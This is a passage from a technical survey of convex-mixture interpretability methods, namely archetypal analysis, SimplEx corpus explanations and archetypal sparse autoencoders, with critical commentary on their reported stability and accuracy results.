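The reason to use these methods is that ordinary archetypal analysis can fail when data lie on a curved surface. Van Dijk and colleagues sampled 2,000 points from a triangle, projected them onto a sphere and reduced the sphere's radius from 1,000 to 0.75. On the large spheres, where the triangle was almost flat, all six methods they compared found its corners. On smaller spheres, the middle of the triangle bulges outwards, so the corners are no longer the only extreme points, and only AAnet found them consistently.

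On images of simple shapes whose position and aspect ratio varied, AAnet recovered the true mixtures best, outperforming the next-best method by 80 percent on average. That method applied ordinary archetypal analysis to the codes of a separately trained autoencoder, so learning the transformation and the archetypes together seems to have helped.

Keller and colleagues generated 10,000 points in eight dimensions as noisy mixtures of three archetypes. The ordinary method located the archetypes accurately. After they applied an exponential to one coordinate, the method missed the archetypes and needed at least five atoms to reach a similar error. They argue that the two extra atoms shouldn't count as extremes of the data. Their network mapped the three true archetypes to the three corners, although they had set the number of archetypes in advance.

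On curved data, accuracy can conflict with the guarantee that outputs stay in the data hull. No point on a sphere is a weighted average of other points on it, so if the data lie on a sphere, a method that stays in the hull can only repeat an example or produce points inside the sphere.

Alcacer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible encoder can map almost any examples to the corners, so which examples count as extreme may depend on the network as much as on the data. Keller, Samarin and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Extremal Representations with Deep Archetypal Analysis*, guide the choice of archetypes by also training the network to predict extra information about each example. For the same set of molecules, predicting heat capacity led to different archetypes from predicting the band gap, an electronic property. They conclude that what is typical depends on the information supplied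 as well as the data.

In another of their experiments, on photographs of posed facial expressions, the three archetypes were happiness, anger and surprise. The network had to represent every other expression as a mixture of these three, and sad faces came out mostly as happiness and anger. Few people would accept this as an account of sadness, even though the weights are convex.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies AAnet to language models. It groups an SAE's atoms into clusters and, for each token, adds up the contributions of the active atoms in one cluster. It then fits AAnet to these sums with different numbers of archetypes and looks for the number beyond which the error stops falling sharply. The sums are partial reconstructions built from unconstrained atoms, so even a version of archetypal analysis that kept its full guarantee would trace them only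 to other partial reconstructions, not to activations.

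## Explaining one input as a mixture of chosen examples

Archetypal analysis fits its atoms to a whole data set, but a doctor who wants to understand a single prediction may prefer a comparison with patients they know. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) describes SimplEx, a method in which the user picks a set of examples, called the corpus. SimplEx then expresses the activation for a new input as a weighted average of the corpus activations.

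The atoms are real examples, as in archetypoid analysis, and the codes are convex. The user has already chosen the atoms, so SimplEx only has to find the code. The corpus doesn't have to come from the network's training data, which the user may not have.

### Projecting an activation onto the corpus hull

Let h be the new activation and h₁, …, h_C the activations of the C corpus examples. The corpus hull is the set of all convex combinations of these examples. SimplEx looks for the point in it that is closest to h,

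ĥ = w₁h₁ + … + w_C h_C

choosing the convex weights w that minimise ‖h − ĥ‖. This is the projection that tests hull membership, with the corpus in place of the full data. The remaining distance is the corpus residual, r = ‖h − ĥ‖. If the corpus consists of the empty, snow and dog pictures, the activation (1,1) has ĥ = (0.5,0.5) and the residual is the 0.71 calculated earlier.

Crabbé and colleagues optimise C free numbers and pass them through softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive weights that sum to one. Every intermediate solution is therefore in the corpus hull, so stopping the optimiser early can only overstate the residual. Softmax can't give a weight of exactly zero, so to get a list of K examples they add a penalty that pushes all but the K largest weights towards zero.

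### Why the weights carry over to the output

Mixing the inputs themselves would not explain a prediction, because a nonlinear network's output for the average of two patients' records generally differs from the average of its two outputs. SimplEx avoids this by working at the last hidden layer and requiring the step l from there to the output to be linear. Then

l(ĥ) = w₁l(h₁) + … + w_C l(h_C)

and the weights that reproduce the activation also reproduce the output.

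Suppose the output is x₁ + x₂, the amount of snow plus the amount of dog. It is 0 for the empty picture and 1 for each of the other two. The point (0.5,0.3) has weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so its output is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8, the same as adding its coordinates. If the final layer also adds a constant, the mixture contains that constant once because the weights sum to one, whereas weights that summed to two would double it.

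Affine weights would carry over equally well, but they aren't shares.

The residual limits how far the mixture's output can be from the network's real output:

‖l(h) − l(ĥ)‖ = ‖l(h − ĥ)‖ ≤ ‖l‖ × r

Here ‖l‖ is the largest factor by which the final layer can lengthen a vector. For (1,1), the output is 2 and the mixture's output is 1, so the error is 1. The layer x₁ + x₂ lengthens vectors by at most √2 and the residual is √0.5, so the bound is √2 · √0.5 = 1, equal to the error. If the output were x₁ − x₂, the bound would still be 1 but the error would be zero, because the difference between h and ĥ does not change x₁ − x₂.

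Both results depend on the final step being linear. The part of the network after an earlier layer is nonlinear, so shares computed at that layer would describe the activation but not the prediction. Classifiers usually end with a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Crabbé and colleagues leave the softmax out, so their results apply to the scores.

### Tracing the weights back to input features

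A list of similar patients doesn't show what makes them similar. For this, Crabbé and colleagues choose a baseline input, such as a black image or a patient with average values, and move in a straight line from it to each corpus example. The *integrated Jacobian* of a feature is the part of the resulting change in activation that comes from that feature:

jᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) × ∫ ∂g/∂xᵢ dt

where xᵢ and xᵢ⁰ are the feature's values in the example and the baseline, g is the map from inputs to activations, and the integral runs along the line. Added over all features, these vectors give the full difference between the example's activation and the baseline's. To get one number per feature, SimplEx measures how far each vector points along the shift from the baseline to the new activation.

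If the residual is zero, the products of these numbers and the corpus weights sum to one over all examples and features. Otherwise they account for the shift to ĥ, not to h. The result also depends on the baseline, and some inputs along the line may be unlike any real patient.

Crabbé and colleagues tested the scores on MNIST images of handwritten digits. They blacked out the highest-scoring pixels in each of 500 corpus images and measured how much the residual grew for 100 test images. They compared this with blacking out pixels chosen using integrated gradients, a similar method that scores features by their effect on the output. When they blacked out only a few pixels, the residual grew more with their scores than with integrated gradients. When they blacked out more, the two methods did equally well.

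*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) also explains an input through a corpus. It scores features by how much they make the input's activation more similar to the corpus than to a contrasting set, but it does not assign each example a weight in a mixture.

### How many examples an accurate mixture needs

The main accuracy tests used two data sets, and both networks had 50 coordinates in the last hidden layer.

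Crabbé and colleagues used two data sets. The first held the records of 240,486 American patients with prostate cancer. Because 93.8 percent of them had survived or died of something else, the researchers extracted a balanced subset of 42,000. They trained a small network to predict death from the cancer, and it was correct for 85 to 86 percent of the test patients. The corpus was a random sample of 100 training patients. The second data set was MNIST, which has 70,000 images, and its corpus had 1,000.

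In both cases the mixtures explained nearly all the variance in the activations and outputs of test examples, and accuracy levelled off at about five contributing examples. By Carathéodory's theorem, an exact description in 50 dimensions may need up to 51 examples, so the mixtures used far fewer than the worst case. The outputs were generally easier to approximate than the activations.

Crabbé and colleagues compared SimplEx with averages of the K nearest corpus examples, weighted either equally or towards the closer ones. These averages became more accurate as K grew, then less accurate as they included irrelevant examples. SimplEx did better throughout. This is partly by construction, since the averages also lie in the corpus hull and SimplEx searches that hull for the closest point. SimplEx also approximated the output better, which is stronger evidence because it doesn't optimise that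 directly.

Another baseline used the representer theorem, which writes a network's output as a sum of contributions from its training examples. Each contribution depends on the network's error on that example and on how similar the example's activation is to the new input's activation. This baseline did far worse than always guessing the average output. On the cancer data, its R² score was around −66 million, where 1 is a perfect approximation and 0 is equivalent to guessing the average. But the theorem requires the whole training set and a network at a stationary point of its training loss. Crabbé and colleagues used only the corpus, and they acknowledge that deep networks rarely reach such a point. The result shows that the theorem is unsuitable for a small corpus, but it doesn't test the theorem under its own conditions.

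### Detecting patients unlike the corpus

A residual can also flag inputs that the corpus doesn't cover. Crabbé and colleagues tested this using a corpus of American patients and a separate set of 100 American and 100 British patients. The British patients tended to be older and at an earlier clinical stage. When all 200 were ranked from largest residual to smallest, British patients appeared earlier than in rankings based on nearest-neighbour averages, though some American patients resembled British ones and the separation was imperfect.

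SimplEx doesn't always outperform nearest-neighbour methods. When handwritten letters were mixed with the digits, both found the letters about equally well. SimplEx did best again on artificial time series.

A doctor could reasonably be more cautious about a patient with a large residual, although ordinary held-out data can have large residuals too. A small residual is not evidence that the prediction is right. If a new patient has the same activation as a corpus patient whom the network misclassifies, the residual is zero and the network makes the same prediction for both. The bound compares the network's output with a mixture of its other outputs, and all of them may be wrong.

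### Two doctors, two explanations

If the user knows the true outcomes for the corpus, they can check whether the network was right about the examples with the largest shares. Crabbé and colleagues imagine an American and a British doctor, each with a corpus of 1,000 patients from their own country. They show two British patients whom the network misclassified.

For one patient, both doctors see a mixture mostly of misclassified patients, so both have reason to doubt the prediction. For the other, the American doctor sees very similar patients whom the network classified correctly, and so would trust the prediction, which is wrong. In the British doctor's mixture, the patient with the largest share was misclassified.

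Crabbé and colleagues conclude that only the British corpus matters for a British patient. That is sensible here, but users often won't know which population is relevant. They can't always tell from the residual either, because two corpora with no examples in common can both reproduce an activation exactly.

The two patients are also only illustrations and do not test whether misclassified corpus examples predict errors. Testing this would require counting how often such examples appear for correct predictions as well. Crabbé and colleagues warn against medical use of these models because some of the patient records break the standard rule for grading tumours.

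The same corpus can give several explanations. Crabbé and colleagues prove that the weights are unique if the corpus activations are affinely independent, meaning that none is an affine combination of the others. In 50 dimensions, at most 51 examples can meet this condition, and their corpora had 100 or more. When several sets of weights are equally accurate, the result depends on the optimiser's starting point, which gives all examples equal weight, and on any penalty for using many examples.

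The problem is smaller for activations outside the corpus hull. The closest hull point is then on the boundary, so every example with a positive weight lies on the same flat face of the hull, as with an archetype on the boundary. If the examples on that face are affinely independent, the weights are unique. ReLU makes affine independence less likely because it sets many coordinates to exactly zero, which can put many examples on the same face.

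### What ten clinicians thought

Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians an explanation of the network's prediction that a patient they called Joe would die of prostate cancer. The explanation described Joe as a mixture of 66 percent Bill, who had died of the disease, and 34 percent Max, who had survived. The clinicians then rated their agreement with five statements.

| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
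|---|---|---|---|
| The value of the weights is important | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Making the weights equal loses valuable information | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| It is important to know which features make two patients more or less similar | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| It is important that clinicians can choose the corpus patients | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| If Bill had not died of his cancer, Joe's prediction would be in doubt | 6 | 1 | 3 |

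The clinicians clearly wanted the information about features, but their support for the weights was weaker. Crabbé and colleagues write that most clinicians thought equal weights would hide something valuable, but only five of the ten did.

Half of them saw no need to choose the corpus, although being able to choose it is one of the method's main claimed advantages. Crabbé and colleagues reply that this freedom has no downside, because a clinician who doesn't want to choose can use a sample of the training data. But their own example of the American doctor shows that the choice of corpus can make a wrong prediction look well supported.

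The study measured clinicians' opinions of one explanation. They made no decisions with it, so we don't know whether SimplEx would help them notice a wrong prediction. The study also didn't check how they understood the weights. A reader could easily mistake Bill's 66 percent weight for Joe's probability of dying. Suppose Bill's score for death is 3 higher than his score for survival, and Max's is 1 lower. Their probabilities of death are then 95 and 27 percent. The weighted average of the score differences is 0.66 × 3 − 0.34 × 1 = 1.64, which gives Joe an 84 percent probability of death. Taking the weighted average of the two probabilities instead would incorrectly give 72 percent.

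### Later methods

Practical tools have used SimplEx with its convex weights unchanged. *AutoPrognosis 2.0*, a system for building clinical prediction models, includes it as an example-based explanation method. In *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making through fair interpretable machine learning*, Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2024) applied it to a network that predicts when patients in intensive care could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. Their display lists similar past patients, shows each patient's importance and the contribution of each feature, and marks whether the network's prediction for that patient was correct. They designed the display with infectious disease clinicians but did not test whether the explanations were accurate or useful.

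*AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions* covers a later randomised study by the same group. Some clinicians received the system's predictions and explanations together, so comparing them with the others can't isolate the effect of the explanations. According to CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), the researchers still want prospective trials before widespread use.

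*Accountability in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses corpus examples to make decisions as well as to explain them. It learns from records of past decisions and uses the convex hull of as few examples as possible, in principle d + 1 in d dimensions. In its experiments, allowing too many examples made decisions worse and risked a larger residual. With an exact projection, extra examples cannot increase the residual, so any increase would have to come from how the method selects or weights them.

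Convex weights can also serve to explore a model around one input. Konstantinov, Kozlov and colleagues (2024), in *Dual feature-based and example-based explanation methods*, take the input's K nearest neighbours and find the corners of their convex hull. They draw random convex weights on these corners, run the model on each resulting mixture, and fit a simple formula that predicts the model's output from the weights. In the linear version,

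output ≈ b₁λ₁ + … + b_dλ_d

the λ are convex weights but the coefficients b are not. Setting λ₁ to one and the rest to zero shows that b₁ is the estimated output for the first corner, not its share of the input being explained.

This method mixes inputs instead of activations, so it works with any model, but the mixtures may be inputs that never occur. Konstantinov and colleagues say it solves the problem of testing a model on points outside the range of its data. That holds only if the data fill the hull. If the data form a ring, for example, the hull of the whole data set includes the empty middle. Mixing only the input's neighbours reduces this risk, though they may not surround the input.

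*SIMAP* (Gonzalez-Diaz, 2024) represents each input as a convex combination of the corners of a simplex. An earlier type of network used training examples as the corners. SIMAP instead starts from one large simplex around all the data and subdivides it, so the corners are no longer training examples. An input's weights within a simplex are unique, which removes the ambiguity of SimplEx.

*Kernel Affine Hull Machines as Compute-Efficient Encoders for Frozen Semantic Spaces*, by Kumar, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), uses affine hulls to estimate the probability that a text belongs to each of several clusters, then mixes cluster prototypes in those proportions. Because the weights represent probabilities, the mixture is in principle convex, not merely affine as the method's name suggests. But training adjusts the prototypes, so they aren't real examples, and the method is meant to encode search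 queries quickly rather than to explain them.

*Revisiting What Makes a Good Context Subset* (2026) selects examples for a language model's prompt by repeatedly picking the one whose vector points most nearly in the direction of the unexplained part of the query's vector. This is a form of matching pursuit, which generally doesn't constrain the sign or sum of the weights, so the resulting combination may not be convex or affine. In the paper, "explanation" explicitly means geometric reconstruction, not something a person can interpret.

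The reader of a convex mixture also has to judge how the differences between the examples and the new case affect the prediction, which may be too much work. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method from house valuation, in which an appraiser takes the price of a similar house and adjusts it for differences in size or location. The simplest version averages the outcomes of similar examples, using convex weights based on similarity. The full version changes one attribute of each example at a time until it matches the new case, and tracks the model's prediction at each step. In user studies, people estimated values more accurately with these adjusted examples than with unadjusted ones. However, the adjusted examples are hypothetical, and the studies compared them with a similarity-weighted average of outcomes, not with a projection of activations like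 SimplEx's.

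## Sparse autoencoders with atoms tied to the data

SimplEx requires a user to pick examples, and the usual algorithm for archetypal analysis is too slow for hundreds of millions of activations. SAEs can handle that much data, but their atoms can lie far from it. The archetypal SAE of Fel and colleagues combines an SAE's encoder with the kind of dictionary used in archetypal analysis, in which every atom is a weighted average of activations.

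Fel and colleagues mainly wanted to make SAEs more stable. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed can learn very different dictionaries from the same data. On DINOv2, the second most important atom for the class "rabbit" in one run had no close counterpart in another (cosine similarity 0.58). This instability is a problem because an atom that a researcher has already interpreted may disappear after retraining.

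### Atoms as averages of centroids

In archetypal analysis the dictionary is D = WA, where each row of W holds convex weights on the activations. With 2,000 atoms and 250 million DINOv2 patches, W would have 5 × 10¹¹ entries. Fel and colleagues therefore run k-means first and replace A with a matrix C of 32,000 cluster averages, or centroids:

D = WC

This reduces W to 64 million entries. C stays fixed during training. At every step, the program sets negative entries of W to zero and divides each row by its total, so each atom remains a weighted average of centroids. The encoder can come from any kind of SAE. Most of the experiments used the encoder from a TopK SAE, which keeps only the k largest weights in each code.

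Fel and colleagues tried four other ways of choosing C, including outlier detection and taking the corners of the hull after projecting the activations onto ten principal components. K-means worked best on DINOv2.

The relaxed archetypal SAE lets atoms leave the hull of the centroids by a short distance:

D = WC + Λ

Training adjusts both W and Λ, but no row of Λ can be longer than δ, the relaxation bound. (In the paper's formula δ limits the squared length, but the published code limits the length itself.) Fel and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 1. If an activation has 768 coordinates with a variance of 1 each, its typical length is about 28. With δ = 1, Λ could shift an atom of that length by less than 4 percent of its length, but it could make a very short atom point in any direction.

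### What the constraint guarantees

Without relaxation, every atom lies in the convex hull of the data, because an average of centroids is also an average of activations. A reader can list the examples behind an atom, but the list is long because each DINOv2 centroid averages about 7,800 patches.

The guarantee for reconstructions is weaker than the one for atoms. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) explains that an SAE limits how many atoms a code uses but not their total weight, so the reconstructions are only guaranteed to lie in the conic hull of the data, not in its convex hull.

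With relaxation, an atom can lie up to δ outside the hull, and these displacements can add up. A code z gives the reconstruction

zD = zWC + zΛ

If the weights in z sum to s, the last term can have length up to sδ, so the reconstruction can lie that far outside the conic hull. Because nothing limits s, the relaxation bound limits how far an atom can deviate but not how far a reconstruction can.

Using centroids also shrinks the hull. Fel and colleagues prove that replacing A with C loses nothing if C includes the corners of the data hull. But a centroid is an average, so it can't be a corner unless every example in its cluster is identical.

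Suppose two snow pictures lie at (1,0) and (0.8,0.1), two dog pictures at (0,1) and (0.1,0.8), and an empty picture at (0,0). K-means with three clusters gives the centroids (0.9,0.05), (0.05,0.9) and (0,0). Every weighted sum of these with non-negative weights has at least one eighteenth as much dog as snow, so no code can reproduce the snow picture at (1,0). The closest reconstruction is about (0.997, 0.055), which adds a trace of dog.

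A relaxation bound of 0.05 solves this by letting the snow atom move to (0.9,0), and a weight of 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 then gives (1,0) exactly. A bound of 0.1 would also allow an atom at (0.9,−0.05), which has less dog than any picture and lies outside even the conic hull of the data.

Centring the data removes these limits on direction, as it does for convex NMF. If the centroids span the whole space, an archetypal SAE on centred data can match any ordinary SAE in principle, even without relaxation. Any difference in behaviour must then come from where its atoms start and how training moves them.

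### Reconstruction, stability and closeness to the data

Fel and colleagues compared six methods on DINOv2, each with 2,000 atoms and similar sparsity. They used three main measures:

- **R²** is the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstructions explain.
- **Stability** compares the dictionaries from two runs. It pairs each atom in one with a different atom in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible, then reports that average.
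- **The out-of-distribution score** is the distance score already used for convex NMF: one minus the cosine similarity between an atom and the nearest activation, averaged over the atoms. Lower is closer.

If one run gives the atoms (1,0) and (0,1) and another gives (0,1) and (0.8,0.6), the best pairing has similarities of 1 and 0.8, so the stability is 0.9.

| Method | R² (percent) | Stability | Out-of-distribution score |
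|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with a penalty on large weights | 83.9 | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| TopK SAE | 89.5 | 0.542 | 0.551 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 89.9 | 0.539 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4 | 0.925 | 0.430 |
| Convex NMF | 55.5 | 0.933 | 0.087 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3 | 0.927 | 0.060 |

The relaxed archetypal SAE explained almost as much variance as the TopK SAE, and its dictionaries varied far less from run to run. But Semi-NMF was just as stable even though its atoms can lie anywhere, so high stability doesn't require a hull constraint.

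In *Archetypal SAEs*, a shorter account of the work, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) say that a stability of 0.4 or 0.5 means that retraining replaces almost half the concepts. That is one possibility, but the average would also be 0.5 if every atom had turned by 60 degrees.

The paper also offers a mathematical argument for stability, but it proves very little. It bounds the difference between two archetypal dictionaries with k atoms by

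√k × ε + 2√k × ‖A‖

where ε is the difference between their data sets and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in the data. If the data sets are identical, ε is zero but the second term remains. No point in the hull is longer than the longest example, so any two dictionaries in the hull meet this bound, however different they are. The case for stability therefore rests on the experiments.

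The out-of-distribution score also doesn't test whether an atom is in the hull, because it compares only the atom's direction with those of individual activations. For the original three pictures, an atom at (1.5,0) is outside the hull but gets a perfect score of 0, because it points in the same direction as the snow picture. An atom at (0.5,0.5) is inside the hull but scores 0.29. In high dimensions, an atom in the hull can score much worse. The average of 25 perpendicular activations of equal length has a cosine similarity of 0.2 with each of them, so it scores 0.8 if no other activation is closer in direction. The relaxed archetypal SAE's low score shows that its atoms point in nearly the same directions as individual activations, which hull membership alone would not guarantee.

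### Matching the directions a classifier uses

Fel and colleagues' plausibility benchmark tests whether a dictionary contains directions that the network uses. An image classifier has a weight vector for each class, and the score for that class depends on how far the activation points along this vector. The benchmark finds the atom most similar to each class's weight vector and averages the similarities over all classes. An average of 1 means every class has an atom in exactly the same direction as its weight vector.

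| Network and number of atoms | TopK SAE | Archetypal, δ = 0 | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, 512 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| ConvNeXt, 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| ResNet, 512 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| ResNet, 32,000 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ViT, 512 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| ViT, 32,000 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

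The archetypal SAEs usually did better than the TopK SAE. The TopK SAE did poorly on ConvNeXt, where it scored only 0.17 after training. The best match among 32,000 random directions in 2,048 dimensions would score about 0.09.

On ConvNeXt with 512 atoms, the SAEs with looser bounds (δ = 0.1 and δ = 1) scored below the ordinary SAE. With 32,000 atoms, δ = 1 gave the best result on all three networks, although it allows atoms to lie farthest from the hull.

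This makes sense because a classifier's weight vector isn't an activation and needn't resemble one. To tell dogs from snow, a classifier could use the direction (−1,1), which raises the dog score for dog and lowers it for snow. The point in the triangle most similar to this direction is the dog picture, with a cosine similarity of 0.71, but a free atom could match it exactly. Plausibility therefore measures something other than closeness to the data, and a hull constraint can lower it.

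### Finding the objects in a collage

The identifiability benchmark uses images with known contents. Fel and colleagues generated pictures of objects in twelve categories, such as gems, flowers and potions, with 9 to 20 different objects in each. They pasted four objects into each collage and trained every method on the network's activations for 2,000 collages per category. Each dictionary had as many atoms as there were objects. For each object, they searched for the atom and threshold that best predicted whether a collage contained it.

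On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE was right 95 percent of the time, to within half a percentage point, with or without relaxation. The TopK SAE reached 81 percent and semi-NMF 83 percent. Convex NMF reached 76 percent, slightly less than k-means at 77 percent. Results on the other three networks were similar.

These percentages should be read against a high baseline. If the four objects in a collage are all different, always answering "absent" is right 56 percent of the time with 9 possible objects and 80 percent with 20. No method can score below this baseline, because the search includes thresholds so high that the answer is always "absent". Convex NMF may have learned almost nothing about which objects were present.

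Convex NMF and the archetypal SAE both keep their atoms in the data hull, so that constraint can't explain the gap of 19 percentage points between them. The archetypal SAE also has a trained encoder and atoms that start at k-means centroids. An ordinary TopK SAE with the same starting atoms would help separate these causes, but Fel and colleagues didn't include one.

They also describe individual atoms from a 16,000-atom dictionary for DINOv2. One was active on the shadows of dogs, another on barbers but not their customers, and a third on the edges of petals. The relaxed archetypal SAE had separate atoms for a rabbit's ears, face and paws, while the TopK SAE's atoms were less clearly divided. These are selected examples, so they show that such atoms exist but not how common they are.

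### Two runs with the same starting point

Brzozowski and Chung argue that archetypal SAEs are stable because every run starts with the same atoms. In the published code, W starts as an identity matrix, so each atom starts at a different centroid. Two runs with the same centroids therefore begin training with identical dictionaries, although their encoders may differ. Ordinary SAEs usually start from random atoms, so a stability comparison gives archetypal SAEs a large advantage.

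They tested this with the public example code for archetypal SAEs, which uses DINOv2 activations for images of rabbits, and repeated the test on the middle layer of Pythia-160m. They centred the activations in both cases. They measured the distance between dictionaries as one minus the stability score, so lower values mean more similar dictionaries.

| Method and starting atoms | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia distance | Pythia R² |
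|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal SAE without the constraint, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK SAE, shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The last two rows are not independent evidence. Without the constraint, the archetypal SAE becomes an ordinary TopK SAE that starts at the centroids, so the two programs do the same calculation and, as Brzozowski and Chung point out, their results have to agree.

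In those rows, an ordinary SAE with the same starting atoms was more stable than the full archetypal SAE on both networks and explained more of the variance. In these experiments, the shared starting atoms were enough to make the SAE stable, and adding the hull constraint made it less stable.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result that helps explain why the starting atoms matter so much. After 10 percent of training, most atoms of one SAE still pointed in almost the same direction as at their random initialization, even though reconstruction had already mostly stopped improving. If atoms barely move, two runs that start with the same atoms will end with similar ones, so their agreement is little evidence that the atoms correspond to anything in the network.

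Starting each run from the same fixed centroids is still useful, because it can give researchers a similar dictionary each time. But runs that begin with the same atoms don't find them independently, so stability across those runs can't serve as evidence that an atom is real, which is how people often use it. Fel and colleagues also mention tests in which they changed 5 or 10 percent of the data, but for archetypal SAEs these tests are relevant here only if they recomputed the centroids each time.

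### Starting the runs apart

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from *stabilization*, where runs that start apart grow more alike. To test for stabilization, they trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 50 million tokens of text and tracked the distance between pairs of runs. They measured this distance by matching each atom to the nearest atom in the other dictionary, and multiple atoms could share the same match.

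Two archetypal SAEs with randomly chosen W and Λ started at a distance of 0.88, about as far apart as random directions would be. The distance fell to about 0.35, so the runs converged, but ordinary TopK SAEs with random starting atoms reached about 0.17. The hull constraint therefore didn't help the runs agree, and in this test it seems to have slowed their convergence.

Brzozowski and Chung overstate the difference when they describe the archetypal SAE as converging at roughly half the rate of an ordinary SAE. Its remaining distance was twice as large as the ordinary SAE's, but that distance had fallen by 0.53, about three quarters of the drop of about 0.71 that an ordinary SAE would have shown from a similar starting distance.

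The random start may also have put the archetypal SAE at a disadvantage. If the random weights in W are spread over thousands of centroids, each atom starts as an average close to the mean of the data, far from most activations. The method normally starts each atom at a centroid, so starting each run from a different set of centroids would test the constraint under conditions closer to normal use.

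With shared centroids, the distance stayed at zero in this experiment. Brzozowski and Chung explain that δ limits how far each atom can move, so two runs can be at most 2δ apart. This explanation is mistaken because δ limits only Λ, and training can also change W. Even with δ at zero, a change in W could move an atom from the snow picture to the dog picture. Their other experiment shows such movement, since archetypal SAEs that shared centroids ended 0.170 apart on Pythia and 0.243 on DINOv2. That experiment used different training data and a stricter distance, which may explain why the runs looked less alike.

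### Cosine similarity when the data lie far from zero

Both stability and the out-of-distribution score use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors from the origin. If all the activations lie far from the origin on the same side, they have similar directions even when they are quite different. For example, the atoms (1,0) and (0,1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3,3) to both gives (4,3) and (3,4), which are just as far apart but have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

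Fel and colleagues describe a standardisation step that would normally remove this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. If the published scores come from uncentred activations, the offset makes dictionaries look more stable and atoms look closer to the data than they are. If the activations were centred, the cosine scores are sound, but the conic guarantee excludes nothing in the span of the data.

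The offset can't explain the whole stability result. After Brzozowski and Chung centred the data, the archetypal SAE was still more stable than a TopK SAE with random starting atoms, with a distance of 0.243 versus 0.433 on DINOv2.

The stable rank, another of Fel and colleagues' scores, supports the same conclusion. It is the total squared length of a dictionary's atoms divided by the part of that total that lies along the strongest single direction. The relaxed archetypal SAE had a stable rank of 5.9, compared with 141.6 for the TopK SAE. Fel and colleagues regard the low value as a sign of structure, but a common offset would also lower it. If all atoms have length one, a stable rank of 5.9 means that their average similarity is at most 1/5.9, or 0.17, and an offset of that size would not give unrelated dictionaries a stability of 0.93.

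Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. They tested one class of images and one layer of one language model, using only the settings in the public example code. The constraint might help with different settings or longer training. Fel and colleagues used all of ImageNet and compared several networks, but without a control for the starting atoms. They do not appear to have published a reply as of October 2026.

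The dispute is only about stability. Brzozowski and Chung write that building atoms from representative data points gives the atoms a clear geometric meaning and limits their length, which may be useful for visualising them or comparing them with known prototypes. Neither paper tested whether people understand such atoms better than ordinary ones.

### Results on language models

Fel and colleagues tested archetypal SAEs only on vision models. On Pythia, a language model, the archetypal SAE explained 76 percent of the variance, compared with 91 percent for an ordinary SAE that started at the same centroids. On DINOv2, a vision model, the figures were 54 and 57 percent.

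Brzozowski and Chung attribute this loss to the smaller set of dictionaries that the constraint allows. But they had centred the data, so the archetypal SAE could in principle have matched the ordinary one by using shorter atoms and larger weights. The loss more likely arose because training didn't find such a solution. Better optimisation might reduce it, though nobody seems to have tried this on a language model.

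Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report a more severe failure in *HiPACE*, which studies feature absorption, where an SAE uses one shared "fruit" atom for apple, banana and pear instead of giving each its own. In their model, each kind of fruit is a vector v + αr, where v is common to all fruit and r is unique to that kind. All these directions are perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose k kinds are present and each active atom adds a penalty of λ.

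- Coding each kind separately costs λk and leaves no error.
- Using only the fruit atom costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k.

Using the fruit atom therefore gives a lower loss when λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). For archetypal SAEs, Zhang and colleagues multiply this threshold by 1 − k/K, where K is the number of kinds in the family. With two of four kinds present, the threshold halves, so absorption should start at a lower λ.

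They call this argument a heuristic, and it assumes that no weighted average of examples can equal a single kind of fruit. Their own simulated data violate this assumption. Each of the eight kinds is present independently with a probability of 0.3, so about 2.5 percent of the examples (nearly 500 of 20,000) contain only apple, and each of these lies in the data hull by definition.

Zhang and colleagues mention only in an appendix that an archetypal SAE collapsed on activations from Pythia. For each family of words, they found each word's strongest atom and calculated the share of words that had the most common strongest atom. The share was 1 for the archetypal SAE, so all the words in each family had the same strongest atom.

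Something other than absorption may explain this result. If the activations were uncentred, an atom pointing along their common offset could be strongest for every word in every family. The score also failed an earlier test on ordinary SAEs, where Zhang and colleagues predicted a clear negative correlation with their theoretical threshold but found a positive one of 0.41. They concluded that family size distorts the score, because a small family is more likely to share a strongest atom by chance. They don't describe how they trained the archetypal SAE, so poor settings could equally have caused the collapse.

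## Real points outside the hull and unrealistic points inside it

Keeping atoms or reconstructions in the data hull helps a reader only if points inside the hull are realistic and points outside it are not. Neither condition holds in general. In high dimensions, an ordinary new input usually produces an activation outside the hull of earlier activations, and the hull contains averages that resemble no real activation.

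### Why a new example rarely falls in the hull

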